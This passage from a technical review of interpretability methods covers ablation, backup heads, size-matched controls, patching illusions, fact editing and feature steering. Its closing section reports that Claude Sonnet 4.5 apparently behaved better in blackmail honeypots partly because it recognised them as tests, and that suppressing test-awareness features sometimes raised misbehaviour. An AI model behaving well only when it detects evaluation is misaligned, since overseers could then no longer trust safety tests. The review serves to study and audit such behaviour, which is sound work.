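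These fits depend heavily on the measurement at λ = 1. Without it, two of the later heads no longer had a reliable slope, while a head in an earlier layer, which the intervention cannot affect, appeared to have one. The larger study covers only one type of judgement at one position in the text and uses directions chosen for their connection with words about truth, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for other directions.

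### Dormant until needed, or always pushing the other way?

The disagreement affects how researchers should study compensation. If it comes from connections that are always active, researchers could measure them with small changes to the intact model and estimate how much a full ablation will understate a component's importance. If it comes from dormant backups, small changes may not detect them, and researchers will have to remove several components together.

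Gong and colleagues' own measurements suggest that the name-mover backups are not fully dormant. They add 0.57 to the margin when the name movers are intact. Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers gradually and measured how much the margin fell when they then removed a backup:

| Share of name movers' output removed | Average loss from removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
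| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The backups' importance rises by almost the same amount at each step, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* would predict. But these are averages over eight heads, and the average could also rise steadily if each head switched on at a different point.

The backup name movers already support the right name before the ablation, so "release of opposition" does not describe them very well either. They behave more like helpers that the name movers partly suppress, whereas the description fits head 10.7 and the Qwen unit well. A negative γ means only that a component contributes more when the core is weaker. For instance, one attention direction in Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.302 and a γ of −0.083. Its fitted contribution rises from 0.22 to 0.30 when the core is neutralised, so it supports the right verdict throughout.

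A component can also look dormant while following the dose law. For example, one unit in Mistral-7B has an own value of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093, so its fitted contribution is 0.002 with the core intact and 0.095 at λ = 0. Someone who measured only these two points would probably call it a dormant backup. A truly dormant component would have to contribute nothing under normal conditions and also not respond to small changes in the core.

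The two methods also tend to find different components. Suppose a head subtracts 1 from the margin when the name movers are present and does nothing when they are absent. Removing the name movers stops this subtraction, which offsets 1 unit of the loss. But the effect of removing the head itself shrinks from 1 to 0, so its growth score is −1 and conditional co-ablation ranks it below a head that does nothing in either case. The method is suited to finding heads that take over work, but it can miss heads that stop opposing the answer. This may be why the eight documented backups account for only half of the compensation in GPT-2 small.

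Head 10.6 is a good candidate for a real switch. Gong and colleagues found that its direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after they removed all three name movers. The dose study found no reliable response in the same head, but it changed only two of the name movers, replaced their outputs instead of deleting them, and measured the head's total effect. Varying the dose of all three name movers and measuring both the direct contribution and the total effect of head 10.6 would show whether the results conflict.

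Researchers could measure each backup head's contribution separately while weakening the name movers by 5% or 10%. If a backup is always connected to the name movers, its contribution should begin to rise immediately, whereas a dormant backup's should stay flat until the name movers have been weakened past some threshold. A curved response would not prove that a head is dormant, because another component in between may cause the curve. In the dose study, head 11.10 had a strongly curved response, which became almost straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers.

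Another test, which neither study included, would be to amplify the name movers (λ above 1). Under the dose law, the backups would then contribute less than normal, at least for small increases. A dormant backup should not respond, because it is already off.

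## How can the loss of a feature be told apart from general damage?

Ablating part of a network changes its activations, and a large enough change at a sensitive point can cause errors regardless of what information it removes. A well-chosen replacement value reduces the harm that Li and Janson call spoofing, but even the best constant moves the activation away from its original value. Researchers therefore also need a control, which is a change of the same size in the same place that is unrelated to the feature.

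### A disturbance of the same size

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* applies such a control to an image classifier that combines two kinds of block, Mamba mixers and attention mixers. Each block adds its output x, whose average is x̄, to the residual stream, so mean ablation amounts to adding

Δ = x̄ − x

The control keeps x and adds a shuffled copy of Δ, with the same numbers assigned to different channels. For example, (3, 0, 0, −4) might become (0, −4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5, so they push the stream equally far. The content effect is

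C = accuracy after the shuffled change − accuracy after the real ablation

If later layers read only the first channel, the real ablation changes their input by 3 and the shuffled change has no effect, so C is positive. C is zero if a change in any direction disturbs those layers equally.

The smallest model, MambaVision-T, classified 82.19% of 50,000 images correctly, and removing one block lowered its accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points. Averaged over its 12 blocks, the shuffled changes did about as much damage as the real ablations (C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016).

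Ablating an attention mixer called L2B4 caused a loss of 1.13 points, the largest of any block, but a control that made shuffled changes of the same size at the same place caused a loss of 1.29 points. The ablation loss is no more than one would expect from any change of this size at this place, so it is not evidence that the network depends on L2B4's information, even though an ordinary ablation study would rank L2B4 as the most important block. L2B4 may still supply useful information, because the ablation removes the block's output while the control keeps it and adds noise, so the two losses could have different causes.

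The study ran the same test on two classifiers without Mamba mixers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that the test could detect content at all. The table shows some of the most extreme results, in percentage points, with DeiT-Small's layers numbered from 0.

| Part removed | Loss from real ablation | Loss from shuffled change | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T, L2B4 | 1.13 | 1.29 | −0.16 |
| DeiT-Small, layer 1 | 9.66 | 5.44 | +4.22 |
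| DeiT-Small, layer 0 | 1.36 | 10.11 | −8.75 |
| Swin-T, fourth block | 1.92 | 0.92 | +1.01 |
| Swin-T, last block | 0.81 | 2.06 | −1.25 |

Positive and negative effects can cancel in an average. DeiT-Small's average C was only −0.11 points, despite large effects in its first two layers. MambaVision-T's narrow interval is therefore weak evidence by itself. The results for individual blocks are more convincing, because only one of the 12 had a C reliably different from zero, and its value was +0.19.

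The large negative value in DeiT-Small also shows a weakness of the control. Shuffling can move large numbers into channels that normally hold small ones, which may do more harm than the ablation. A second control avoids this by flipping the signs of randomly chosen channels. It gave nearly the same average for MambaVision-T (−0.005), but it is a weaker test because it leaves about half of the channels exactly as the real ablation would.

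Another caveat in the study is that removing a single block from MambaVision does little damage. The average loss was 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, compared with 1.66 in Swin-T and 2.10 in DeiT-Small. A block whose removal causes a loss of only 0.1 points cannot have a content effect of +1. The typical size of C relative to the typical damage was 0.20 in MambaVision-T, 0.24 in Swin-T and 0.91 in DeiT-Small. By this measure MambaVision-T resembles Swin-T, and it is distinctive in tolerating the loss of any one block.

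That tolerance depends on the images. C for the first Mamba mixer was +0.08 points on clean photographs and +4.07 points on photographs with random noise added. A block can therefore seem dispensable because the network doesn't need it for the test images.

### Removing blocks together

Removing all the blocks of one type did far more damage than expected from removing single blocks. The table gives the losses for MambaVision-T in percentage points.

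| Blocks | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together | Loss from shuffled changes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Mamba mixers | 1.06 | 3.90 | 1.80 |
| 6 attention mixers | 2.96 | 20.58 | 7.81 |

For the control in the last column, the study used the same shuffle for all the blocks of a stage. Shuffling each block's change separately would destroy any alignment between the changes and make the control too mild. Two changes of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way, but only to 1.41 if they are perpendicular.

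Across three model sizes, removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as removing them one at a time and adding up the results. Under the shared shuffle, the ratio was only 1.4 to 2.5. This is good evidence that the blocks' content matters and that single removals had hidden this, much as the backup heads in GPT-2 small hid the importance of the name movers. The result does not show that attention matters more than Mamba, because the attention mixers always come later within a stage and their position could explain the difference.

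A positive content effect C can show that the direction of a change mattered, but not which property of the image the network lost. The control matches the size and place of the change but not its direction, and later layers may be especially sensitive to the directions in which a block usually writes. Identifying the lost property requires tests on tasks that depend on it and tasks that do not.

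### Is the damage specific to one task?

In five language models, Li and Subramani compared the circuits for six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. They defined the task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of the examples. They also built circuits from single MLP units in the same way.

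One study tested whether circuits are consistent, meaning that different examples of a task use the same parts of the network, and whether they are specific to the task. Its specificity gap is how much accuracy on a task falls after removing that task's circuit, minus the average fall after removing each of the other five tasks' circuits.

| Measure | Heads and MLP blocks | Single MLP units |
|---|---|---|
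| Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss compared with removing random parts, as a share of original accuracy | 56% | 49% |
| Specificity gap, replacing activations with zeros | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, replacing activations with means | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

The circuits of heads and blocks were consistent across examples but not specific to their task. Removing a task's circuit did far more damage than removing random components, but removing a different task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. A random control can therefore show that some parts matter without showing that they matter for this task in particular. The circuits of single units were specific to their task, but few units recurred from one example to the next. Both findings held when ablation set activations to their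 means instead of to zero.

The size of the circuits explains part of this result. The circuit for an addition example contained an average of 23.7 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B, and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. Circuits this large must overlap, and removing any one circuit may disable the model too thoroughly for any difference between tasks to appear. The random control is also unfair in these cases, because too few MLP blocks remain outside the circuit to form a set of the same size. With a second scoring method, whose circuits overlapped less, the extra loss over the control was only 11%, and the specificity gap was 5.4 points.

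Removing the circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy unchanged, an exception to the pattern for single units. Li and Subramani found a likely reason when they repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with sparse autoencoder features. Removing the 256 features shared by most examples left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between sentences. Keeping only the parts common to most examples can therefore leave out the parts that produce the answer.

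### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even damage to a single task can mislead researchers about what a part does. Of the 3,510 transistors in the Atari processor that Jonas and Kording studied, 385 stopped one or two of the three games when disabled. A transistor whose loss stops only Donkey Kong would pass both kinds of control, because disabling many other transistors does nothing and the other two games still start. But such a transistor only helps with simple operations such as addition.

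Suppose that a transistor carries a 1 into the highest digit of a sum, and that of the three games tested, only Donkey Kong adds numbers that large during startup. Disabling the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong among the three, but it would also stop a fourth game that added such large numbers. The selective damage shows which of the tested games needed the transistor, but not what it computes.

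The same mistake is possible with circuits of single units. Addition was the only one of Li and Subramani's six tasks built around numbers, so units that merely read or write digits could look specific to addition. Asking the model to copy a number would help distinguish them from units that add, because units that read or write digits should matter for copying too, while units that add should not.

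Jonas and Kording suggest their experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated one function, for instance by making the processor repeat the same mathematical operation at every step. They note that neuroscientists can rarely find a behaviour that uses only one aspect of the brain. Researchers who study language models can at least write many tasks that share one suspected operation but otherwise differ.

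### When the intervention creates the effect

An intervention can also work through a hidden pathway of the kind that Grant and colleagues warn about. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with activation patching, in which researchers copy an activation, or its component along one direction, from a run on one input into a run on another. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output y:

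h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The network outputs x, and only h₃ contributes to that output. The first unit also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second unit would affect the output, but it is always zero.

The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 does not involve h₃. Patching along v from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 5, as if v stored the input. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs, and the second unit, which is normally inactive, passed it to the output.

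Ablation can produce the same mistake. Removing everything along v leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), so the output is 0 for every input. Setting h₃ to zero also makes the output 0 for every input, so we cannot tell from this result whether v or h₃ carried x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. In the indirect object identification task, the model uses information about which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to train two directions that would change this information when patched. One was in the MLP units of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit margin, where 100% means the model no longer preferred either name.

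| Patched activation | MLP units | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction cannot affect the output by itself. A matrix turns the layer's 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect. Most of the direction's apparent influence depended on the disconnected part. Patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random ones. Removing the part of the residual stream direction that the name movers do not read made little difference.

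In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such results as discoveries about how networks represent information. They also object that the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of the model's answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the logit margin is a better measure, because several components share the signal and one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself.

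Wu and colleagues also object that the test in the table's last row can reject a correct explanation. They applied it to h₃ in the three-unit network. Without the disconnected part of its direction, patching from 5 into 1 gave only 1.8. But the remaining vector has a length of only 0.45, and rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. The misleading direction v also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one direction and both vectors reduce to it. So the test cannot distinguish h₃ from v in this network, which is a different problem from the one Wu and colleagues describe.

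Comparing a direction with the whole activation is more informative. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for a linear approximation. Under this approximation, a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP layer, the learned direction has an effect of 46.7% and the whole layer has an effect of −8%, so the rest of the layer would have an effect of about −55%. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could really contain two such opposing signals, but they doubt that MLP layers generally do.

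Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to how researchers train the directions. In distributed alignment search, a direction usually scores better the more it changes the output, so training tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the activation would normally cancel. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a learned direction in the last state before the output changed the judgement of a film review three times as much as copying the whole state. Across fourteen models, most of the excess in this last state disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input. By their standard, the effect of Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction is also somewhat inflated, at 140.7% compared with 123.6% for the whole activation.

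### Finding a fact and changing it

Many researchers check where a model stores something by changing the suspected location and observing the output. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind this check on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. They located each fact with causal tracing, which corrupts a sentence's subject and then restores a few layers. They then replaced the fact with a false one using ROME, which edits one weight matrix in an MLP block.

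Edits did not work better where tracing had found the fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact by making the right answer less probable. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to predict, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

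Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit at one layer can override information from the others. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information, which is a separate question from where an edit works best. Makelov and colleagues propose that the editing method ROME can also work through a dormant pathway. They approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with interventions along single directions. These interventions failed almost completely when they removed the part of each direction that cannot affect the output.

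Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing, often no better than updating the whole model. But they argue that choosing a location by its role in recalling the fact can still be useful. For facts about athletes, they used probes to find the MLP layers where the athlete's sport first becomes readable, and edited only those layers.

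In tests on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, these edits were generally more robust when the question was changed to multiple choice. When Guo and colleagues retrained a model on half of the old facts and tested it on the other half, the old facts were also harder to recover. Edits to the same number of weights in random components were less robust. The location of an edit may therefore matter little for changing the answer to one prompt but more for changing what the model can still recall.

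### Checks for a careful study

A control can give a misleading result when researchers run it only once. With a single shuffle, three blocks of MambaVision-B, the largest of the three models, seemed to have content effects of 0.12 to 0.14 points. Averaged over ten shuffles, the effects were 0.00 to 0.09 points.

A small effect may also mean that the method cannot detect anything. A Mamba mixer adjusts some of its parameters to each input, and fixing these parameters in one block of MambaVision-T lowered its score by at most 0.23 points. To test the method, the study applied the same code to a Mamba language model that was copying random tokens, a task that needs these adjustments. Copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero. Fixing the parameters in all six of MambaVision-T's mixers at once lowered its score by 1.14 points, so the adjustments did matter in this model.

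| Check | Error it would have caught |
|---|---|
| Make a change of the same size at the same place, with several random versions | Treating the loss from removing L2B4 as evidence that the network needs its information |
| Try the method on a network known to need the feature | Mistaking a method that does not work for evidence that a feature is unimportant |
| Remove similar parts together | Estimating the loss of six attention mixers at 3 points instead of 21 |
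| Recompute average activations when the inputs change | Missing a content effect of 0.23 points in MambaVision-T on larger images, which averages from smaller images had hidden |
| Remove the circuits of other tasks | Treating MLP blocks that every task needs as a mechanism for addition |
| Add tasks that share the suspected operation | Concluding that a transistor used for arithmetic is specific to Donkey Kong |
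| Patch the whole layer as well as the learned direction | Concluding that GPT-2's eighth MLP layer tells later layers which name came first |
| Change the question format and retrain briefly | Concluding that a model has lost a fact because one prompt no longer produces it |

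## When do suppressing and amplifying the same feature disagree?

Adding a feature can produce a behaviour even though removing the feature leaves that behaviour intact. Removing a feature can also stop a behaviour that adding it does not produce. Both patterns can arise from the way a feature combines with others.

### Two tiny networks

Let a and b be the strengths of two features, each normally 0 or 1. The output y is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it does not. In one network, either feature is enough:

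y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

In the other, the behaviour requires both:

y = ReLU(a + b − 1)

| State of the features | y if either is enough | y if both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Both active | 1 | 1 |
| Both active, then a removed | 1 | 0 |
| Neither active | 0 | 0 |
| Neither active, then a added | 1 | 0 |

Removing feature a tests whether it is necessary, and adding it tests whether it is sufficient. Neither property implies the other, because a is sufficient but not necessary in the network where either feature is enough, and necessary but not sufficient in the network that requires both.

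The results also depend on which features are already active. Removing a stops the behaviour in the either-is-enough network if a is the only active feature, and adding a produces the behaviour in the both-required network if b is already active.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) applies the same logic to activation patching, which can break a behaviour by inserting activations from an altered prompt, or restore it by inserting the original activations into the altered run. Backup heads resemble the network where either part is enough, while a chain in which one head depends on another resembles the network that needs both.

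Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and an MLP unit responds to the two words together. Breaking either component stops the behaviour. In a run on random words, restoring the head alone doesn't produce "Prize", because the unit still doesn't receive "Peace". Restoring the unit alone does, because its original activation already reflects both words. A component may therefore pass the sufficiency test only because it comes last in the circuit.

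*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that most methods of finding circuits rely on breaking components, so they cannot fully recover groups in which any one component is enough. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares the results of breaking and restoring components to infer how they work together. It classifies connections found only by breaking as cases where both are required, and those found only by restoring as cases where either is enough.

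*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) studied how models that read images and text judge directions such as left and right. Its results look like the both-required network. Ablating a small set of attention heads removed at least 90% of the behaviour, while keeping only selected heads and ablating the rest restored nothing until the selection included nearly all of them. But ablating most of a model's heads does a lot of general damage, so this is a harsher test than adding a feature to an intact network.

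### Multiplying and adding

There are two common ways to amplify a feature. If its strength is f and its direction is d, a researcher can multiply the strength by a factor m or add a fixed amount c:

h′ = h + (m − 1)f·d (multiplying)

h′ = h + c·d (adding)

A factor of 0 removes the feature, 1 leaves it alone, and anything above 1 amplifies it. A negative factor reverses its sign.

| Operation | New strength if f = 0 | New strength if f = 2 |
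|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Add 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Subtract 4 | −4 | −2 |

Adding a fixed amount to a feature's strength can activate an inactive feature and show whether it would start a behaviour that is absent, but multiplying cannot, because the strength stays at zero. Subtracting a fixed amount also differs from removing the feature, because it can push the strength below zero, which normally never happens with a sparse autoencoder's features.

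In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) suppressed and amplified features in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Setting one autoencoder feature to zero had no effect on the robot's success in 28% to 92% of concept-task combinations, depending on the model. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, meaning that several features carry each concept. But some of the features may have been inactive or unused.

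The effect of ablation also depended on how the features were chosen. In the model π0.5, the success rate stayed at 93% after ablating features associated with a concept, but fell by 14 percentage points after ablating features that tracked the arm's movements.

The damage from more extreme factors varied by model. Multiplying features by −3 lowered π0.5's success rate by 84 points but OpenVLA-OFT's by only 6. Multiplying by 9 lowered GR00T N1.5's success rate by 68 points, and multiplying by 5 lowered SmolVLA's by 3. A factor of −3 changes the activation four times as much as removal does, so the 84-point drop does not show that π0.5 needs those features. Nor does the damage from a factor of 9 show that the features normally hinder the task, since a useful signal can do harm when it is far too strong.

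To test addition, Grant, Zhao and Wang replaced the robot's instruction with filler words and added a direction to the activations at the instruction's position. They computed the direction from the average difference in activations between runs with the real instruction and runs with the filler. The table shows how often π0.5 completed the intended task.

| Input to π0.5 | Successes in 150 attempts |
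|---|---|
| Real instruction | 139 |
| Filler | 12 |
| Filler, with the task's direction added | 113 |
| Filler, with a random direction of the same size added | 6 |
| Filler, with another task's direction added | 2 |

Adding one direction was therefore enough to supply most of a missing goal. The experiment did not test whether adding that direction could also override a competing instruction.

In SmolVLA, adding a single direction failed in all 150 attempts, but adding a different vector at each position of the instruction succeeded in 26 of 50. An addition can therefore fail because the researcher added the signal in the wrong form, even when the model uses that information.

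### One direction, tested both ways

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) both added and removed the same direction in Llama 3.3 70B. The model received 100 requests that conflicted mildly with its trained values, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. It answered 58 and asked a clarifying question in response to the other 42.

Using half of the requests, Jalal-Kamali computed a direction at layer 40 of 80 by subtracting the average activation before an answer from the average before a clarifying question. The direction was then scaled to length 1, and different multiples of it were added to the residual stream. The next table shows how often the model asked a clarifying question on the other 50 requests for each multiple.

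| Amount added | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

For the removal test, Jalal-Kamali ablated the direction at all 80 layers because later layers could otherwise add it back. Jalal-Kamali then repeated the experiment with the two halves of the requests swapped.

| Clarifying questions | First test half | Second test half |
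|---|---|---|
| No change | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

Here both tests broadly indicate that the direction contributes to the behaviour, but they differ on how much the behaviour depends on it. Removal left 9 clarifying questions in the first half, while subtracting 12 left none. Subtraction can push the model towards answering even when something else prompted the question, so the 0% result does not mean that every clarifying question depended on this direction.

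The questions that remained after removal may have come from other directions, or from error in the fitted direction, which was only an estimate. The directions fitted on the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. If their errors were independent, each would have a similarity of about 0.91 with the direction they both approximate. Removing the estimate would then leave about 42% of the original signal's length, which might be enough to prompt some questions.

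The random direction is a weak control. In a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only about 1% of the stream's length, so removing it changes the stream very little. Removing it still altered the wording of 42 of the 50 responses in one half and 44 in the other. A fairer comparison would remove an unrelated direction along which the activations vary as much as they do along the tested direction.

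The addition results had no random control, and the largest addition was about as long as the residual stream itself, which had a median length of 12.1. The smaller changes are less likely to have created abnormal activations. Subtracting 3 reduced clarifying questions from 40% to 16% of responses, while adding 3 raised them only to 50%, or five more responses.

### When several features share a job

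Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, argue that ablation understates the role of features that share a function. They studied how Gemma-3-4B represents whether the speaker is its default assistant, an assigned persona such as a talking dog, or a character in a story. They prefer amplification because several autoencoder features may carry parts of one representation, and because the model may hold the same information at several tokens, so it can recover what a researcher removes at one of them. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it.

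The either-is-enough network works this way. Removing all the suspected features together would help distinguish features that serve the same function from features the model never uses.

Amplification can push a model into states outside its normal range. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that their method does this. They added or subtracted twice a feature's highest recorded activation at every token, although one feature that they connect with immersion in a role is normally active at only 1–3% of tokens.

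The both-required network shows how this can mislead. Suppose that b is absent and a researcher raises a to 2, twice its normal maximum:

y = ReLU(2 + 0 − 1) = 1

At its normal value of 1, feature a produces nothing without feature b. Amplifying a makes the behaviour appear even when b is missing, as if a were sufficient, because a's extra strength substitutes for b.

Danilov and colleagues also tested 50 random directions at this scale in each of three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them met the standard for a consistent effect used for real features. A consistent effect is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a particular function.

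The content of the effects was more informative. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that met the standard had no effect that held across most of the test settings, compared with 21–26% of the real features. Some real features made personas behave more like an AI assistant, but none of these random directions did. That absence means little in the two later layers, because at the rates found among real features, one would expect fewer than one such direction in each, compared with about three in the earliest layer.

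Danilov and colleagues provide better support with a gentler experiment, in which they changed some features linked to vivid, immersive writing by only a quarter or half of a typical peak activation. Adding these features still moved the model's internal state away from the default assistant and towards the personas, more than would be expected from random autoencoder features. Excessive strength is therefore a less likely explanation for these features' effect, although the experiment measured activations and not text. Danilov and colleagues also caution against treating the features they link to immersion as necessary or sufficient.

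### Using values the network normally takes

Researchers can avoid extreme values by copying a feature's strength from one natural input to another. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, did this to study when a model declines to answer for lack of knowledge. They paired questions about things the model knows, such as a famous film, with questions about things it does not, such as an obscure one. "Installation" copies the feature's value from the unfamiliar question into the familiar one, and "removal" copies it the other way. Each score is the resulting change in behaviour as a share of the natural difference between the two kinds of question.

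For example, suppose a model declines 80% of unfamiliar questions and 20% of familiar ones. If installing the feature raises the rate for familiar questions to 35%, it has reproduced 15 points of the 60-point gap, a score of 0.25.

One autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B had seemed to control whether the model declines questions about unfamiliar things. When earlier researchers added the feature's direction at about twice the length of the residual stream vector, the model declined nearly every such question. Che and Li reproduced this strong effect, but values within the feature's natural range barely changed the model's behaviour. Installing these values transferred only a small fraction of the natural difference. The same method did detect an effect of natural values for a direction that controls refusals, so the weak result was not simply due to an insensitive method.

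They then tested directions computed from the average difference between known and unknown subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing the direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, while in Gemma removing it had the stronger effect and installing it had a weak one. The two tests, each used alone, would therefore suggest different answers about which model depends on the direction.

In a third test, "downstream rescue", Che and Li disrupt an earlier part of the model and then restore only the feature. If either of two features is enough and the disruption turns off both, restoring one should bring the behaviour back. Rescue was weak in Llama, even though its earlier result looks like the either-is-enough network. The direction can produce the behaviour in Llama at natural strength, but the evidence that the model normally relies on it is poor. In Gemma, weak installation and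 weak rescue both fit the both-required network.

These results support the claim that ablation can miss a feature that is able to produce a behaviour. However, producing the behaviour by amplifying a feature, even to a natural strength, does not establish that the model normally uses that feature. Amplifying it to twice its peak activation gives even weaker evidence of normal use.

Feature values that are natural individually can still be unnatural in combination, and the result also depends on how a researcher writes them into the network. Che and Li tested 147 features that help Pythia-70M choose between singular and plural verbs. They reproduced much more of the natural difference by adding changes along the autoencoder's directions than by using a method that matched the target feature values more closely.

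### Doors in the sky

The surrounding activations can determine whether adding a feature has any effect. In the image generator that draws churches, Bau and colleagues chose the 20 units that best matched doors. They set each one to a level it normally exceeds at only 1% of positions, and tried this at every location in 10,000 images.

Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there had been a window, and their size and style suited the building. Adding a door to a tree or the sky was nearly impossible. A researcher who tested only one kind of location might therefore conclude that these units are sufficient for a door, if it was a wall, or that they have nothing to do with doors, if it was the sky.

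Bau and colleagues think the generator has learned relationships between objects that prevent it from drawing nonsense. Later layers may draw a door only when they receive signals from both the door units and a nearby wall, as in the both-required network, which would not require a separate rule against doors in the sky. The automatic count of door pixels could also have missed some doors in strange places, because the model that labels objects was trained on ordinary scenes. But in one example where Bau and colleagues forced the door units on over a tree, no door was visible either.

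One could test whether a door requires both wall and door units by forcing on both sets in a patch of sky. If it does, a door should appear more often than with the door units alone. Removing the door units from existing churches would test whether doors depend on those units. Other units might still produce some of the doors, just as removing 20 tree units left nearly half of the tree pixels.

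## What has suppression shown about things language models represent but do not say?

A language model can represent something that never appears in the text it writes. Suppressing the representation shows whether it affects the model's behaviour. Researchers have used this method to study whether models behave well in safety tests only because they recognise the tests, and why models usually deny having experiences.

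### Why auditors suppress awareness of a test

Before releasing a model, developers test it in honeypots, which are invented situations that tempt it to misbehave. In one, a series of emails gives the model an opportunity for blackmail. If the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

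A model sometimes writes that a scenario looks artificial, but it may also recognise a test without saying so. Auditors therefore suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and run the test again. If misconduct becomes more common, and suppressing unrelated directions just as strongly has no such effect, the good behaviour probably depended on the suppressed representation. If misconduct stays rare, either the good behaviour did not depend on recognising the test or the suppression did not remove that recognition.

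### What happened in Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a document describing the company's tests of its model, reports the effects of suppression in honeypots and in audits that run over several turns of conversation. Two of the representations involved were labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", according to *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an article in Transformer. Both had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read the blackmail emails. When Anthropic suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

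Some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in these tests therefore depended on the suppressed features. But awareness of being tested is unlikely to explain all of the model's improvement over earlier models. According to *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on the card, the model also improved on tests that gave it too little context to tell them from real use.

Another difficulty is that neither feature's label means "this is a test". A feature for suspicious content could also be active on a real phishing email, where suspicion is useful. Suppressing it might make the model less careful in general, which would increase misconduct even if the model still represented the situation as a test. The table shows how researchers could tell three explanations apart.

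| What the suppression removed | Mentions of testing | New probe for awareness, on later layers | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the test | Fewer | Fails | Rises if good behaviour depended on recognition |
| Only the tendency to mention it | Fewer | Succeeds | Unchanged |
| General suspicion | Perhaps fewer | May succeed | Rises in real use as well |

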